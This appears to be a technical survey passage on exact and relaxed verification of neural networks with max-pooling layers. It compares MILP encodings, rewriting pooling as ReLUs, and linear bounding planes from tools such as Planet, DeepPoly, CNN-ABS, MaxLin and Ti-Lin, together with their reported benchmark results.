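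The encodings differ at x₁ = 2.5, x₂ = 2 and x₄ = 3, where the true output is 3. A sharp formulation allows y up to 4.5. This value comes from averaging two true input-output pairs: the inputs 5, 2 and 2 give 5, and the inputs 0, 2 and 4 give 4. The encoding of Tjeng and colleagues allows y up to 4.95, with a₁ ≈ 0.39, a₂ ≈ 0.26 and a₄ = 0.35, so it is not sharp.

To make a formulation ideal, Anderson and colleagues can give each phase its own copy of the inputs. In the example, the phase for x₁ gets copies p₁, p₂ and p₄ that satisfy the bounds multiplied by a₁:

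- 0 ≤ p₁ ≤ 5a₁
- a₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ 3a₁
- 2a₁ ≤ p₄ ≤ 4a₁
- p₁ ≥ p₂ and p₁ ≥ p₄

The phases for x₂ and x₄ get similar copies. Each real input is the sum of its three copies, and y is the sum of p₁ and the copies of x₂ and x₄ in their own phases. If a₁ = 1, the bounds force the copies in the other phases to be 0, so p₁ = x₁ and y = x₁. If the a variables are fractions, the inputs and output are an average of true input-output pairs, one from each phase with a nonzero a. Such a point lies between other points of the relaxation, so it can't be a corner.

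The copies add nine variables to a three-input window. Anderson and colleagues therefore also derive a formulation without them. They drop the requirement that the copied input be the largest in its phase, and then eliminate the copies. For the example, this replaces the upper bounds on y with

y ≤ t₁ + t₂ + t₄,

where

- t₁ is the smaller of x₁ and 5a₁
- t₂ is the smaller of x₂ − (1 − a₂) and 3a₂
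- t₄ is the smaller of x₄ − 2(1 − a₄) and 4a₄.

Choosing one of the two expressions in each line gives eight linear inequalities, and a window with k inputs gives 2ᵏ of them. As with staircase functions, the solver can add these inequalities as needed. It finds the most violated one by picking the smaller expression for each input.

This formulation is hereditarily sharp, meaning it stays sharp after the solver fixes any of the 0/1 variables. It is also ideal for two inputs, and therefore for the ReLU, but not always for three or more. In the example, its relaxation allows x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, x₄ = 3 and y = 3 with a₁ = a₄ = 1/2 and a₂ = 0. The output is correct, but no average of true pairs gives these values of x and a. One pair would have x₁ as its largest input and the other would have x₄. Since x₁ is never negative and averages 1, it is at most 2 in the first pair, and so is x₂. In the second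 pair x₂ is at most 3, so its average is at most 2.5, not 3.

A cheaper improvement is to use a separate constant for each pair of inputs. Anderson and colleagues include this as a tightened big-M formulation. In the example, it consists of

- y ≤ x₁ + 3a₂ + 4a₄
- y ≤ x₂ + 4a₁ + 3a₄
- y ≤ x₄ + 3a₁ + a₂.

The encoding of Tjeng and colleagues uses 4 for both coefficients in the first line, although y − x₁ is at most 3 when x₂ is the largest. The new constants require no extra variables or inequalities and get most of the benefit of the sharp formulation at the test point:

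| Encoding of the three-input window | 0/1 variables | Extra real variables | Largest y at x₁ = 2.5, x₂ = 2, x₄ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary code with M = 4 | 2 | 0 | 6.5, or 5 with the bound y ≤ 5 |
| One variable per input | 3 | 0 | 4.95 |
| One constant per pair of inputs | 3 | 0 | 4.54 |
| Sharp inequalities | 3 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Copied inputs (ideal) | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |

The example treats the inputs as independent within their bounds. The general version by Anderson and colleagues covers the maximum of any affine functions, so it can combine a pooling unit with the convolution before it and account for the pixels its inputs share. The number of inequalities then grows much faster. A 2×2 window after a 3×3 convolution of a one-channel image depends on 16 pixels, which gives up to 4¹⁶ inequalities, or about 4.3 billion.

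Anderson and colleagues measured solve times only on ReLU networks. They trained two digit classifiers with 692 ReLUs and no max-pooling, one normally and one with a penalty that favours small weights. For each they posed 100 queries that let every pixel change by 0.1, with a limit of 30 minutes per query. All methods used Gurobi:

| Method | Mean time, normal training | Mean time, penalised weights |
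|---|---|---|
| Big-M encoding | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Ideal formulation with copied inputs | 890 s | 1,120 s |
| Big-M, adding inequalities of the ideal formulation as needed | 174 s | 9 s |

The times are a form of geometric mean. With the ordinary big-M encoding, 79 of the 100 queries on the first network did not finish. The version with copied inputs was as tight as the full set of inequalities but much slower than adding them gradually. On the second network, it was even slower than the ordinary big-M encoding. These results support the ideal formulation for two-way choices. They don't establish how much a pooling layer would gain, especially since the version without copies is only hereditarily sharp for such a layer.

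### Planet's digit network

Ehlers designed Planet in 2017 partly because Reluplex did not support max-pooling. One test used a small handwritten-digit classifier with 95.05% accuracy. A convolution produces three 13×13 channels, and 48 pooling units with 16 inputs each reduce them to three 4×4 channels. A layer of 8 ReLUs and an output layer of 10 units follow. The pooling units take 768 inputs in total from only 507 values, so their windows overlap.

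The preprint gives the number of phase combinations as 2¹⁶², but its product, 16⁴⁸ · 2⁸ · 2¹⁰, equals 2²¹⁰. The smaller figure would be correct for windows with eight inputs. Either way, the pooling units account for far more combinations than the 18 ReLUs do. Because the windows overlap, many of these combinations can occur only when inputs tie.

Planet ran on one thread of a 1.6 GHz processor. In some queries, it searched for an image that the network would classify as a 2 with a score higher than every other score by a given margin. In others, it checked whether noise could make the network classify a particular image of a 3 as a 4 while the pixels near the border stayed fixed.

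| Query | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A 2 by a margin of 20 | found | 4 min 25 s |
| A 2 by a margin of 30 | found | 32 min 35 s |
| A 2 by a margin of 35 | none within the limit | 4 h |
| A 2 by a margin of 50 | impossible | 4 min 41 s |
| 3 to 4, each pixel changing by up to 8% | impossible | 1 min 47 s |
| 3 to 4, each pixel changing by up to 12% | none within the limit | 4 h |
| 3 to 4, changes in adjacent pixels differing by up to 5% | impossible | 9 min 2 s |

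The queries about a 2 were hardest at margins between those Planet could reach and the one it could rule out. Gurobi also failed to find an image with a margin of 35 within four hours, even after Ehlers added Planet's linear relaxation of the network to Gurobi's constraints.

The relaxation made more difference on another network, which predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. It has six inputs, a layer of 40 linear units, max-pooling over groups of four, a layer of 19 ReLUs and two outputs. Without the relaxation, Gurobi and the general SMT solver Yices were too slow to be practical. With it, Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet in most cases, and Yices improved but remained slower. Much of Planet's advantage therefore came from the relaxation, which other solvers could also use.

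### False counterexamples from large constants

A big-M encoding is exact only if its 0/1 variables are exactly 0 or 1. MILP solvers compute in floating point and accept values within a small tolerance of 0 or 1. Gurobi's default tolerance is 10⁻⁵, so it may treat a₁ = 0.99999 as 1. In the running example, the first upper bound then becomes y ≤ x₁ + 0.00004 instead of y ≤ x₁. If the translator had used 10⁶ instead of 4, the bound would become y ≤ x₁ + 10. For the inputs 3, 2 and 2.5, the solver could then return y = 13 unless a separate bound on y prevented it.

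A later layer could turn such a value into a false counterexample. Tight constants therefore make the answers more reliable as well as faster to compute. This kind of error loosens the constraints, so it doesn't exclude real counterexamples by itself.

The collision network is a good test for numerical errors because some of its 500 queries are extremely close to the point where the answer changes. Ehlers generated the queries by taking 100 examples and using binary search to look for the largest input change that would leave each prediction the same.

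Bunel and colleagues ran several solvers on these queries. Most finished all of them within about ten seconds, but BlackBox returned several incorrect counterexamples. BlackBox passes the network's constraints directly to Gurobi, which constructs its own relaxation. Bunel and colleagues report no such errors on this network for their own big-M encoding, which uses bounds computed from Planet's relaxation. The comparison does not isolate the cause, so it isn't direct evidence that large constants produced the errors.

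They recommend asking the solver to minimise the network's output instead of accepting any solution that violates the property. A plain search can stop at an output of exactly 0, where a tiny error determines the answer, while minimisation tends to reach outputs further below 0. However, Bunel and colleagues also stopped each minimisation at the first negative value. BlackBox ran with this setting too, so minimising did not prevent all the errors.

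Running the original network on the solver's proposed input catches false counterexamples. Bunel and colleagues counted a query as unsolved if the solver's counterexample failed this check, even when a real one existed. After discarding a false counterexample, a verifier still has to continue the search, perhaps with smaller constants or a stricter tolerance, because the failed check does not prove the property.

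## Max-pooling rewritten with ReLUs

Many verifiers accept only affine layers and ReLUs. Reluplex did not support max-pooling, so *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) had to express pooling units with ReLUs to include Reluplex in its comparison. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) converts whole networks into alternating affine and ReLU layers because most tools can handle that form. The rewriting is exact, but it can give the solver more units and cases than encoding the maximum directly as a choice among the inputs.

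### Three ways to write the larger of two values

The shortest rewriting, which we can call the bypass form, is

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

The maximum of two inputs can be written as max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. If a ≥ b, the ReLU returns a − b and the sum is a. Otherwise, it returns 0 and the sum is b. In a query, this adds three variables (the difference, the ReLU's output and the maximum), two linear equations and one disjunction. The sum also needs b unchanged. A query can reuse the variable, but a tool that accepts only alternating affine and ReLU layers has to pass b through a ReLU, which would turn a negative b into 0.

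Bunel and colleagues solve this with a shift form, in which l is a lower bound on b:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − l) + l.

Because b − l is never negative, the second ReLU is always active and adds no cases. Zhong and colleagues use the same trick to carry any linear value through a ReLU layer. In their example, x₁ − x₂ + 1 can fall to −1 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. They raise the constant to 2 so that the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, then subtract 1 in the next layer.

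The shifted network equals the original only where l is a valid lower bound on b. If b < l, ReLU(b − l) + l equals l instead of b. For example, with l = 2, a = 0 and b = 1, the result is 2 instead of 1. Reusing the rewritten network on a larger input region therefore requires recomputing l.

DNNV, the tool that rewrites networks for other verifiers, uses a sign form:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b).

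The last two terms add up to b whatever its sign. This form needs no bounds, so a tool can rewrite the network file before it knows the input region. But if b can have either sign, both extra ReLUs are unstable, and one pair of values has up to three unstable ReLUs. The solver may then have to determine the sign of b as well as which value is larger, which gives four consistent combinations of phases instead of two. The relaxation is also looser. If b lies between −2 and 2, the triangle relaxation lets ReLU(b) and ReLU(−b) each be as large as 1 at b = 0, so their difference can be anywhere from −1 to 1 when it should be 0.

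This problem disappears when pooling follows a ReLU. Then b is never negative, so ReLU(b) equals b and ReLU(−b) equals 0, and bounds show that both extra units are stable.

For a = 3 and b = 2, the bypass form gives 2 + 1, the shift form with l = 1 gives 1 + 1 + 1, and the sign form gives 1 + 2 − 0. All three are exact over the real numbers, but computing them can introduce rounding errors. A native max-pooling unit avoids these errors because it only copies an input. For example, with a = 1.01, b = −100 and three significant decimal digits, a − b rounds from 101.01 to 101, so the bypass form returns 1 instead of 1.01.

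### From pairs to a window

For a larger window, Bunel and colleagues arrange the comparisons in a tree:

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = max(max(x₁, x₂), max(x₃, x₄)).

Write p for the maximum of x₁ and x₂, and q for the maximum of x₃ and x₄. In the bypass form the window becomes

- p = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- q = x₄ + ReLU(x₃ − x₄)
- y = q + ReLU(p − q).

For the inputs 3, 2, 0 and 2.5, this gives p = 3, q = 2.5 and y = 3.

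Each comparison eliminates one value, so k inputs need k − 1 comparisons in any arrangement. The tree needs log₂ k levels, rounded up. *CAPM* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a chain instead. It starts a running maximum m at 0 and adds ReLU(xⱼ − m) to m for each input xⱼ in turn. Starting at 0 is safe because the pooling layers follow ReLUs, so no input is negative. The chain has one level per input, but the first comparison is always stable.

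For networks with integer weights, the tree is as shallow as possible. *The Power of Max Pooling Layer* cites a proof that such a network needs at least ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ + 1 layers, counting the output layer, to compute the maximum of n inputs and 0. For weights that are decimal fractions, the cited bound uses log₃ instead of log₂.

For a window of nine values, three of the tree's four levels leave one value unpaired. In a strictly layered network, this value must also pass through the ReLUs, which takes one extra unit at each of those levels in the shift form and two in the sign form.

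| Form | Window size | ReLU layers | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Shift | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Sign | 4 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Bypass | 9 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Shift | 9 | 4 | 19 | 8 |
| Sign | 9 | 4 | 30 | 30 |

The extra ReLUs in the shift form make the query larger but not harder to split. A preprocessor can remove many of them. For example, Zhong and colleagues' program REDNet merges the always-active ReLUs in a layer into a smaller set before verification.

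DNNV has an optional rewriting pass, ReluifyMaxPool, which the user turns on with an environment variable. It replaces a max-pooling layer with a sequence of convolutions, each followed by a ReLU layer, because one convolution can prepare only one round of pairwise comparisons. DNNV's documentation gives the number of convolutions as 2·lg(n) for a kernel of size n. If n is the side of a square window, this matches the number of rounds in the comparison tree, with two convolutions for a 2×2 window and, after rounding up, four for a 3×3 window.

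The choice of pairs affects how many comparisons are stable. In the window from the previous section, x₁ lies between 0 and 5, x₂ between 1 and 3, x₃ between −2 and 0.5, and x₄ between 2 and 4. Pairing x₃ with x₄ makes that comparison stable, since x₃ can never be larger, but the other two comparisons are unstable. Pairing x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄ makes all three unstable. If the translator first drops x₃, two comparisons remain regardless of the order.

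### Eight combinations instead of four

The k − 1 comparisons have 2ᵏ⁻¹ combinations of outcomes, and unless the bounds rule some out, every one of them can occur. The proof is by induction on the size of the tree. A single input needs no comparison and has one combination. For a larger tree, assume the claim holds for the two subtrees below the final comparison. Then for any chosen combination, some inputs produce the chosen outcomes in the left subtree, and others do so in the right. Adding the same constant to every input on the left shifts the left maximum without changing any comparison there. A large enough constant makes the left maximum larger than the right one, and a sufficiently negative constant makes it smaller, so the final comparison can have either outcome.

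Bounds on the inputs do not always rule out combinations. If the ranges of the inputs share some interval, however short, all 2ᵏ⁻¹ combinations can occur within it, because multiplying all the inputs by the same small positive number and shifting them by the same amount leaves every comparison unchanged.

A window of four thus has 8 combinations of ReLU phases, while the direct choice has 4 phases. A window of nine has 256 combinations, compared with 9 phases. The extra combinations arise because the ReLUs also compare inputs that are not the maximum. For example, if x₁ is the largest of four inputs, then x₁ ≥ x₂ and p ≥ q, and the output is x₁ whether x₃ is larger or smaller than x₄.

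The sign form has more combinations because it also records the signs of x₂, x₄ and q. If every input can be positive or negative, a window of four has 33 consistent combinations, not counting ties.

### Comparisons between inputs that have lost

A solver does not have to try all of these combinations. Suppose it has chosen p ≥ q, so y = p. The comparison between x₃ and x₄ now affects only q, which no longer affects the output. Let r be the variable for ReLU(x₃ − x₄), so q = x₄ + r. If the solver has not split on this ReLU, the relaxation requires r ≥ 0 and r ≥ x₃ − x₄ but may allow r to exceed ReLU(x₃ − x₄).

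Lowering r to its true value turns any solution of the relaxed constraints into one that satisfies the ReLU exactly. This also lowers q, so p ≥ q still holds, and y stays the same. If the relaxed constraints have no solution, the solver can discard the subproblem. Neither case requires a split. In this window, the solver may still need to split only on the comparison between x₁ and x₂.

A solver that starts at the final comparison and follows the winning side down the tree therefore reaches at most one case per input, which gives the same 4 or 9 phases as the direct choice. If it starts with the comparisons at the bottom, it may have to go through all 8 or 256 combinations.

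The argument requires the relaxation to include both lower constraints on r. A verifier that keeps only r ≥ 0 allows q to be smaller than x₃, so x₁ could be selected as the maximum even when x₃ is larger. The solver may then have to split on the losing comparison to rule this out. The argument also requires that nothing else use q. If a translator saves units by sharing q between two overlapping windows, q can lose in one window but determine the output of the other.

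Bunel and colleagues tested reluBaB, which always splits on the first unstable ReLU in the earliest layer that has one. In a rewritten window, it would start at the bottom, whichever input is largest. Their more elaborate rule, BaBSR, estimates how much splitting on each ReLU would improve the bound on the output. The estimate is 0 if the ReLU's output has a coefficient of 0. In y = q + ReLU(p − q), choosing p ≥ q gives q the coefficient 1 − 1 = 0, so the comparison between x₃ and x₄ scores 0. BaBSR can still choose that comparison before it has split on the final one.

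A MILP solver must set the losing comparison's binary variable to 0 or 1. A valid choice always exists once r has its true value, but the solver may branch on the variable before finding it.

### Pooling before the ReLU

When max-pooling follows a ReLU layer and nothing else reads the ReLU outputs, the translator can exchange the two, as the previous section noted:

max(ReLU(x₁), …, ReLU(x_k)) = ReLU(max(x₁, …, x_k)).

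Applying ReLU before or after taking the maximum gives the same result, ReLU(xᵢ), where xᵢ is the largest input, because a ReLU never decreases as its input grows. The same proof works for a leaky ReLU with a positive slope, but not for absolute value. For inputs −3 and 1, taking absolute values first gives 3, while taking the maximum first gives 1.

Software for running networks also swaps the order of these layers. A function in BrainChip's *Source code for quantizeml.models.transforms.relu_maxpool* moves max-pooling ahead of the ReLU and, according to its documentation, produces a strictly equivalent model.

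The layer of 16 filters on a 32×32 image has 16,384 outputs. 2×2 pooling with a stride of 2 groups them into 4,096 windows, and the bypass form needs 12,288 ReLUs for the comparisons. Applying the original ReLUs before pooling brings the total to 28,672. Pooling first leaves only 4,096 values for the original ReLUs, so the total is 16,384, the same as for the ReLU layer alone. With a stride of 1 and enough padding, there are as many windows as inputs, so pooling first does not reduce the number of ReLUs.

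Pooling first can also make the remaining ReLU stable. In the window with known bounds, the maximum is at least 2, so a ReLU after pooling is always active. Applying ReLUs before pooling would leave the one on x₃ unstable, because x₃ ranges from −2 to 0.5.

Swapping the layers lowers the maximum number of unstable ReLUs in a 2×2 window from seven to four in the bypass and shift forms. It raises the number from seven to ten in the sign form, because the values that reach the comparisons can then be negative. A user of ReluifyMaxPool may therefore do better to leave the ReLUs before the max-pooling layer.

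### Native or rewritten

Ehlers argued in 2017 that verifiers should support max-pooling directly instead of simulating it with "a much larger number of ReLU nodes". In his digit network, rewriting the 48 pooling units would add at least 720 ReLUs to the existing 18, and each window would have 32,768 combinations of ReLU outcomes instead of 16 phases. But he did not time Planet on a rewritten version, and a solver that tracks which input wins each comparison would not need most of those combinations.

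Bunel and colleagues reported the opposite preference in 2020. In their tests on digit classifiers, the property contains a maximum over the output labels. They say that handling this maximum directly is conceptually simpler, but that replacing it with ReLUs improved performance. They kept the direct form only in their MILP encoding.

That result is weak evidence about pooling layers. It comes from a footnote without timings and concerns one maximum at the end of a network with 1,226 or 4,804 activation units. Comparing the nine other labels takes eight ReLUs, whereas a pooling layer can need thousands. The improvement may also have come from the tools, because BaBSR and the fast bounds behind it work on ReLUs, and rewriting the maximum lets the verifier use them on the property too.

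The same study included a network with a real pooling layer, the vehicle-collision classifier. Reluplex, which needed the pooling rewritten with ReLUs, and Planet, which did not, were both extremely fast on it. Because they are different solvers, comparing their times does not isolate the effect of the encoding.

The closest later comparison is by Bai and colleagues, who tested CAPM, their verifier that rewrites max-pooling as a chain of ReLUs, against three verifiers with dedicated max-pooling bounds. In one setting, CAPM proved 98% of the images robust, compared with 76% for PRIMA, 73% for DeepPoly and 8% for DeepZ. It was also up to 40 times as fast as PRIMA. These results show that rewriting need not lead to poor bounds. But all four methods are incomplete, and CAPM also differs from the others in how it computes bounds for the rest of the network.

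Bai and colleagues also ran the complete verifier α,β-CROWN. Whenever it had to split cases on their max-pooling networks, it needed more than 13 GB of graphics memory or more than five minutes per image, and they counted those images as unverified. This reflects the memory and time that splitting takes in one implementation and doesn't establish whether a different encoding would have helped.

*Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) keeps the maximum instead of rewriting it with ReLUs. It converts a pooling layer into a fully connected layer with the maxout activation, which returns the largest value in a group.

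No published experiment appears to run one exact verifier on the same pooling layer in both forms. Judged by case counts, native max units are better when a solver supports them, because a poor splitting order then can't multiply the cases within a window. It is unclear whether that advantage outweighs the better-developed bounds and splitting rules for ReLUs. Marabou accepts both max and ReLU constraints, so it could be used to test this.

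## Linear bounds for max-pooling between case splits

An exact solver usually discards a subproblem long before it has fixed the phase of every pooling unit. For each undecided unit, it uses a relaxation that contains all the remaining phases. If the relaxed constraints have no solution, the subproblem needs no further splits. The relaxation affects how many cases a complete search visits, but not its final answer.

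### Planet's constraints

Write lᵢ and uᵢ for the bounds on input xᵢ, and L for the largest lower bound in the window. Planet, the SMT solver of Ehlers, relaxes y = max(x₁, …, x_k) to

- y ≥ xᵢ for every i
- y ≤ Σxᵢ − Σlᵢ + L.

The first line follows from the definition of the maximum. For the second, let vᵢ = xᵢ − lᵢ, which is never negative. If x_m is the largest input, then y = l_m + v_m. Since l_m ≤ L and v_m ≤ Σvᵢ, we have y ≤ L + Σvᵢ.

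These constraints are not the tightest possible, although Ehlers describes them that way. For two inputs between 0 and 1, the second line allows y = 2 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, while the upper bounds on the inputs give y ≤ 1.

The claim does hold if the inputs have lower bounds but no upper bounds. Suppose y ≤ c + Σaᵢvᵢ is valid for all such inputs. Setting every v to 0 shows that c is at least L. Letting one vᵢ grow without limit while the others stay at 0 shows that aᵢ is at least 1, so no valid linear bound can be lower than Planet's at any point. The constraints y ≥ xᵢ need no such assumption because, as Ostrovsky and colleagues point out, they force y to be at least the true maximum.

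### A formula for the upper planes

Later methods also use the upper bounds. Most of their planes, which are linear bounds in several variables, come from a single formula. Let pᵢ = (xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ), so that pᵢ is 0 when xᵢ is at its lower bound and 1 when it is at its upper bound. Then for any constant λ that is at least L,

y ≤ λ + Σ max(uᵢ − λ, 0)·pᵢ.

Ostrovsky and colleagues prove this for part of the range of λ, and the same argument works for the rest. No term in the sum is negative, so it is enough to keep the term for the largest input, x_m. If u_m ≤ λ, then y = x_m ≤ λ. Otherwise the right side is at least u_m·p_m + λ(1 − p_m), which is at least x_m = u_m·p_m + l_m(1 − p_m) because l_m ≤ λ.

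The methods differ in their choice of λ:

- DeepPoly, which uses backward substitution, in effect takes the largest upper bound. Every coefficient is then 0, which leaves y ≤ max uᵢ.
- CNN-Cert, a verifier for convolutional networks, picks the λ that makes the coefficients of the inputs add up to 1, provided that this λ lies between L and the smallest upper bound that is at least L. Otherwise it uses the nearer end of that range.
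- CNN-ABS, the tool of Ostrovsky and colleagues, uses three planes. Their λ values are L, the smallest upper bound that is at least L, and the second-largest upper bound.
- MaxLin, from Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, uses only the second-largest upper bound.
- Ti-Lin uses the third-largest upper bound or L, whichever is larger. Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*, and the current version comes from Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone*.

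The papers state these bounds differently. For example, Ti-Lin's formula has four cases, and Ostrovsky and colleagues write their third plane without λ, although it is the same plane MaxLin uses.

A linear programming solver can keep every constraint y ≥ xᵢ, but backward substitution needs a single lower plane. For this plane, DeepPoly uses the input with the largest lower bound, while MaxLin and Ti-Lin use the input whose interval has the largest midpoint. If the first input lies between 0 and 5 and the second between 1 and 3, DeepPoly uses the second and the other two use the first. CNN-Cert uses an average of the inputs weighted by its coefficients when those coefficients add up to 1.

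### One window under every bound

Return to the window from the earlier sections, without the input x₃, which can never be the largest. The remaining inputs are x₁ between 0 and 5, x₂ between 1 and 3, and x₄ between 2 and 4. Here L = 2, and the upper bounds in decreasing order are 5, 4 and 3. CNN-ABS therefore uses λ = 2, 3 and 4, which gives

- y ≤ 0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₄ − 0.5
- y ≤ 0.4x₁ + 0.5x₄ + 2
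- y ≤ 0.2x₁ + 4.

Ti-Lin uses only the plane for λ = 3, and MaxLin only the one for λ = 4. For CNN-Cert, λ is 35/12, or about 2.92. The table gives the largest y that each method's upper planes allow when all inputs are at their lower bounds, midpoints or upper bounds:

| Method | Upper planes | Lower bounds (0, 1, 2) | Midpoints (2.5, 2, 3) | Upper bounds (5, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True maximum | – | 2 | 3 | 5 |
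| Planet | y ≤ x₁ + x₂ + x₄ − 1 | 2 | 6.5 | 11 |
| DeepPoly | y ≤ 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| CNN-Cert | y ≤ 0.42x₁ + 0.04x₂ + 0.54x₄ + 1.79 | 2.92 | 4.54 | 6.17 |
| CNN-ABS | all three planes above | 2 | 4.5 | 5 |
| MaxLin | y ≤ 0.2x₁ + 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Ti-Lin | y ≤ 0.4x₁ + 0.5x₄ + 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |

The sharp formulation of Anderson and colleagues also allows 4.5 at the midpoints, so no relaxation that treats the inputs as independent can give a tighter bound there. CNN-ABS matches that formulation at every point of this window. Eliminating the 0/1 variables from the sharp formulation leaves one upper plane for λ = L and one for each upper bound above L except the largest. A window with k inputs therefore needs at most k upper planes, although the version with 0/1 variables has 2ᵏ inequalities.

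CNN-ABS includes all of these planes when at most three inputs remain, but it can miss one when there are four. For example, if all four lower bounds are 0 and the upper bounds are 4, 3, 2 and 1, CNN-ABS uses λ = 0, 1 and 3. At the inputs 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, it allows y up to 3.4, while adding the missing plane, λ = 2, lowers this limit to 3.2. Ti-Lin's plane is the missing one, so for a 2×2 window the two methods together give the tightest relaxation.

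Ostrovsky and colleagues prove that their planes are at least as tight as those of Planet, DeepPoly and CNN-Cert combined. For their example of a small network with two overlapping pooling windows, interval arithmetic and the combined older planes both give an upper bound of 7 on the output, while the new planes give 6.5.

### Equal volumes and different splits

Xiao and colleagues choose Ti-Lin's planes to minimise the volume between the upper and lower plane over the box of possible inputs. The average of a linear function over a box is its value at the midpoint, so the best upper plane is the lowest one there. At the midpoint, no upper plane can be lower than the average of the two largest upper bounds on the inputs. This is because there are two opposite corners of the box where the plane must be at least as high as the largest upper bound and the second-largest, respectively, since an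 input reaches that bound there. The plane's value at the midpoint is the average of its values at these corners.

Ti-Lin and MaxLin both reach this minimum, which is (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5 in the example. Ti-Lin is therefore "neuron-wise tightest", as its paper proves, but MaxLin's upper plane is equally tight by the same measure.

MaxLin's paper instead measures the volume for a ReLU layer and the pooling layer after it, taken together. If the upper side of the triangle bounds each unstable ReLU, its height at the midpoint of the ReLU's input interval is u/2, which is also the midpoint of the output interval from 0 to u, so the two planes tie on this measure too. MaxLin's plane is strictly lower only in some cases where the tool records a negative lower bound for a ReLU output, which can happen if the tool's only lower line for the ReLU is y ≥ x.

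Planes with equal volumes can still lead to different numbers of splits. Suppose that in the three-input window a counterexample requires

y − 0.4x₁ − 0.5x₄ ≥ 2.5.

With Ti-Lin's plane, the left side is at most 2, so the solver discards the subproblem immediately. With MaxLin's plane, it can reach 3, at x₁ = 0 and x₄ = 2, so the solver has to split the unit and refute three phases separately. If a counterexample instead requires y − 0.2x₁ ≥ 4.2, only MaxLin's plane rules it out. The better choice depends on the weights of the later layers.

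Keeping all three planes rules out both conditions without a split, but it adds constraints to every linear program. A verifier based on backward substitution could instead adjust λ for each query, since any λ ≥ L is valid.

### Bounding several units together

All of these relaxations bound one pooling unit at a time and ignore any connection between units. Let v₁ and v₂ be between 0 and 1, and suppose that one unit computes max(v₁, v₂) and another max(v₁, 1 − v₂). At v₁ = v₂ = 0.5, even the tightest separate relaxations let both outputs reach 1, for a total of 2, while the true total is 1. The two outputs never add up to more than 1 + v₁, and adding this constraint lowers the limit to 1.5.

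The verifier PRIMA computes joint constraints of this kind for small groups of units, but the number of constraints can grow exponentially in the worst case. Xiao and colleagues say that methods of this type can't verify large models in a feasible time.

CAPM, the verifier of Bai and colleagues that rewrites pooling as a chain of ReLUs, bounds the output through a dual network. When a linear program minimises an output, any feasible solution of its dual gives a valid lower bound, though not always the tightest, so such a method can compute a bound without fully solving the linear program. Bai and colleagues give its running time as O(W²NK), where W is the largest layer width, N the number of units and K the size of the pooling window.

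### Certified radii without case splits

Most experiments with MaxLin measure the certified radius, which is the largest input change for which a verifier can prove that the label stays the same. Xiao and colleagues found it by binary search with 15 steps per image. They replaced only the pooling bounds in existing verifiers and left the rest unchanged, so the comparison isolates the effect of those bounds. The radii below apply to pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, all of which may change:

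| Network | Units | CNN-Cert | Ti-Lin | MaxLin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 layers | 36,584 | 0.01318 | 0.01837 | 0.02083 |
| Digits, 5 layers | 52,872 | 0.01288 | 0.01817 | 0.02712 |
| Small colour images, 5 layers | 71,880 | 0.00115 | 0.00146 | 0.00169 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7 layers | 703,512 | 0.00077 | 0.00123 | 0.00128 |

The paper's claimed gain of up to 110.60% is MaxLin's gain over CNN-Cert in the second row. The gain over Ti-Lin on the same network is 49.26%, and on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, it is only about 4%. Each average covers 10 images. Xiao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 10 and 1,000 images give similar results.

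The claimed speedup of up to 5.13 times comes from another comparison with 3DCertify, which computes many candidate planes for each pooling unit and searches for the best one. On a small digit classifier with sigmoid activations, 3DCertify took 1.01 minutes per image and MaxLin took 0.20 minutes. In this one case, MaxLin's certified radius was also 1.43% smaller. MaxLin took about as long as DeepPoly, which also calculates its planes directly from the bounds.

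These results show that changing only the pooling planes can more than double the radius that a verifier proves before any case splits. A tighter starting bound lets an exact solver settle more queries immediately, but these tests don't count the subproblems that remain for the other queries.

### The planes inside branch-and-bound

The closest evidence about splits comes from Xiao and colleagues, who built both MaxLin and Ti-Lin into α,β-CROWN and let it split ReLUs for up to an hour. The table shows the percentage of images each version proved robust:

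| Network | Pixel change | Images | α,β-CROWN's own planes | MaxLin | Ti-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Conv_MaxPool | 2/255 | 81 | 45.7% | 60.5% | 66.7% |
| Digits, 5 layers | 2/255 | 99 | 9.1% | 68.7% | 85.9% |
| Digits, 8 layers | 2/255 | 99 | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Small colour images, 6 layers | 0.001 | 14 | 7.1% | 57.1% | 85.7% |

The paper's largest reported improvement, 78.6 percentage points, is in the last row, where Ti-Lin proved 12 of the 14 images robust and the original version proved 1.

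The baseline is surprisingly weak. For a five-layer digit network of the same design, DeepPoly proved 90.9% of the images robust without case splits, while α,β-CROWN proved 9.1% with them. Xiao and colleagues had to convert the networks to another file format for α,β-CROWN. They say the conversion affected robustness and that readers should compare results only within one table. The setup may therefore partly explain the low baseline.

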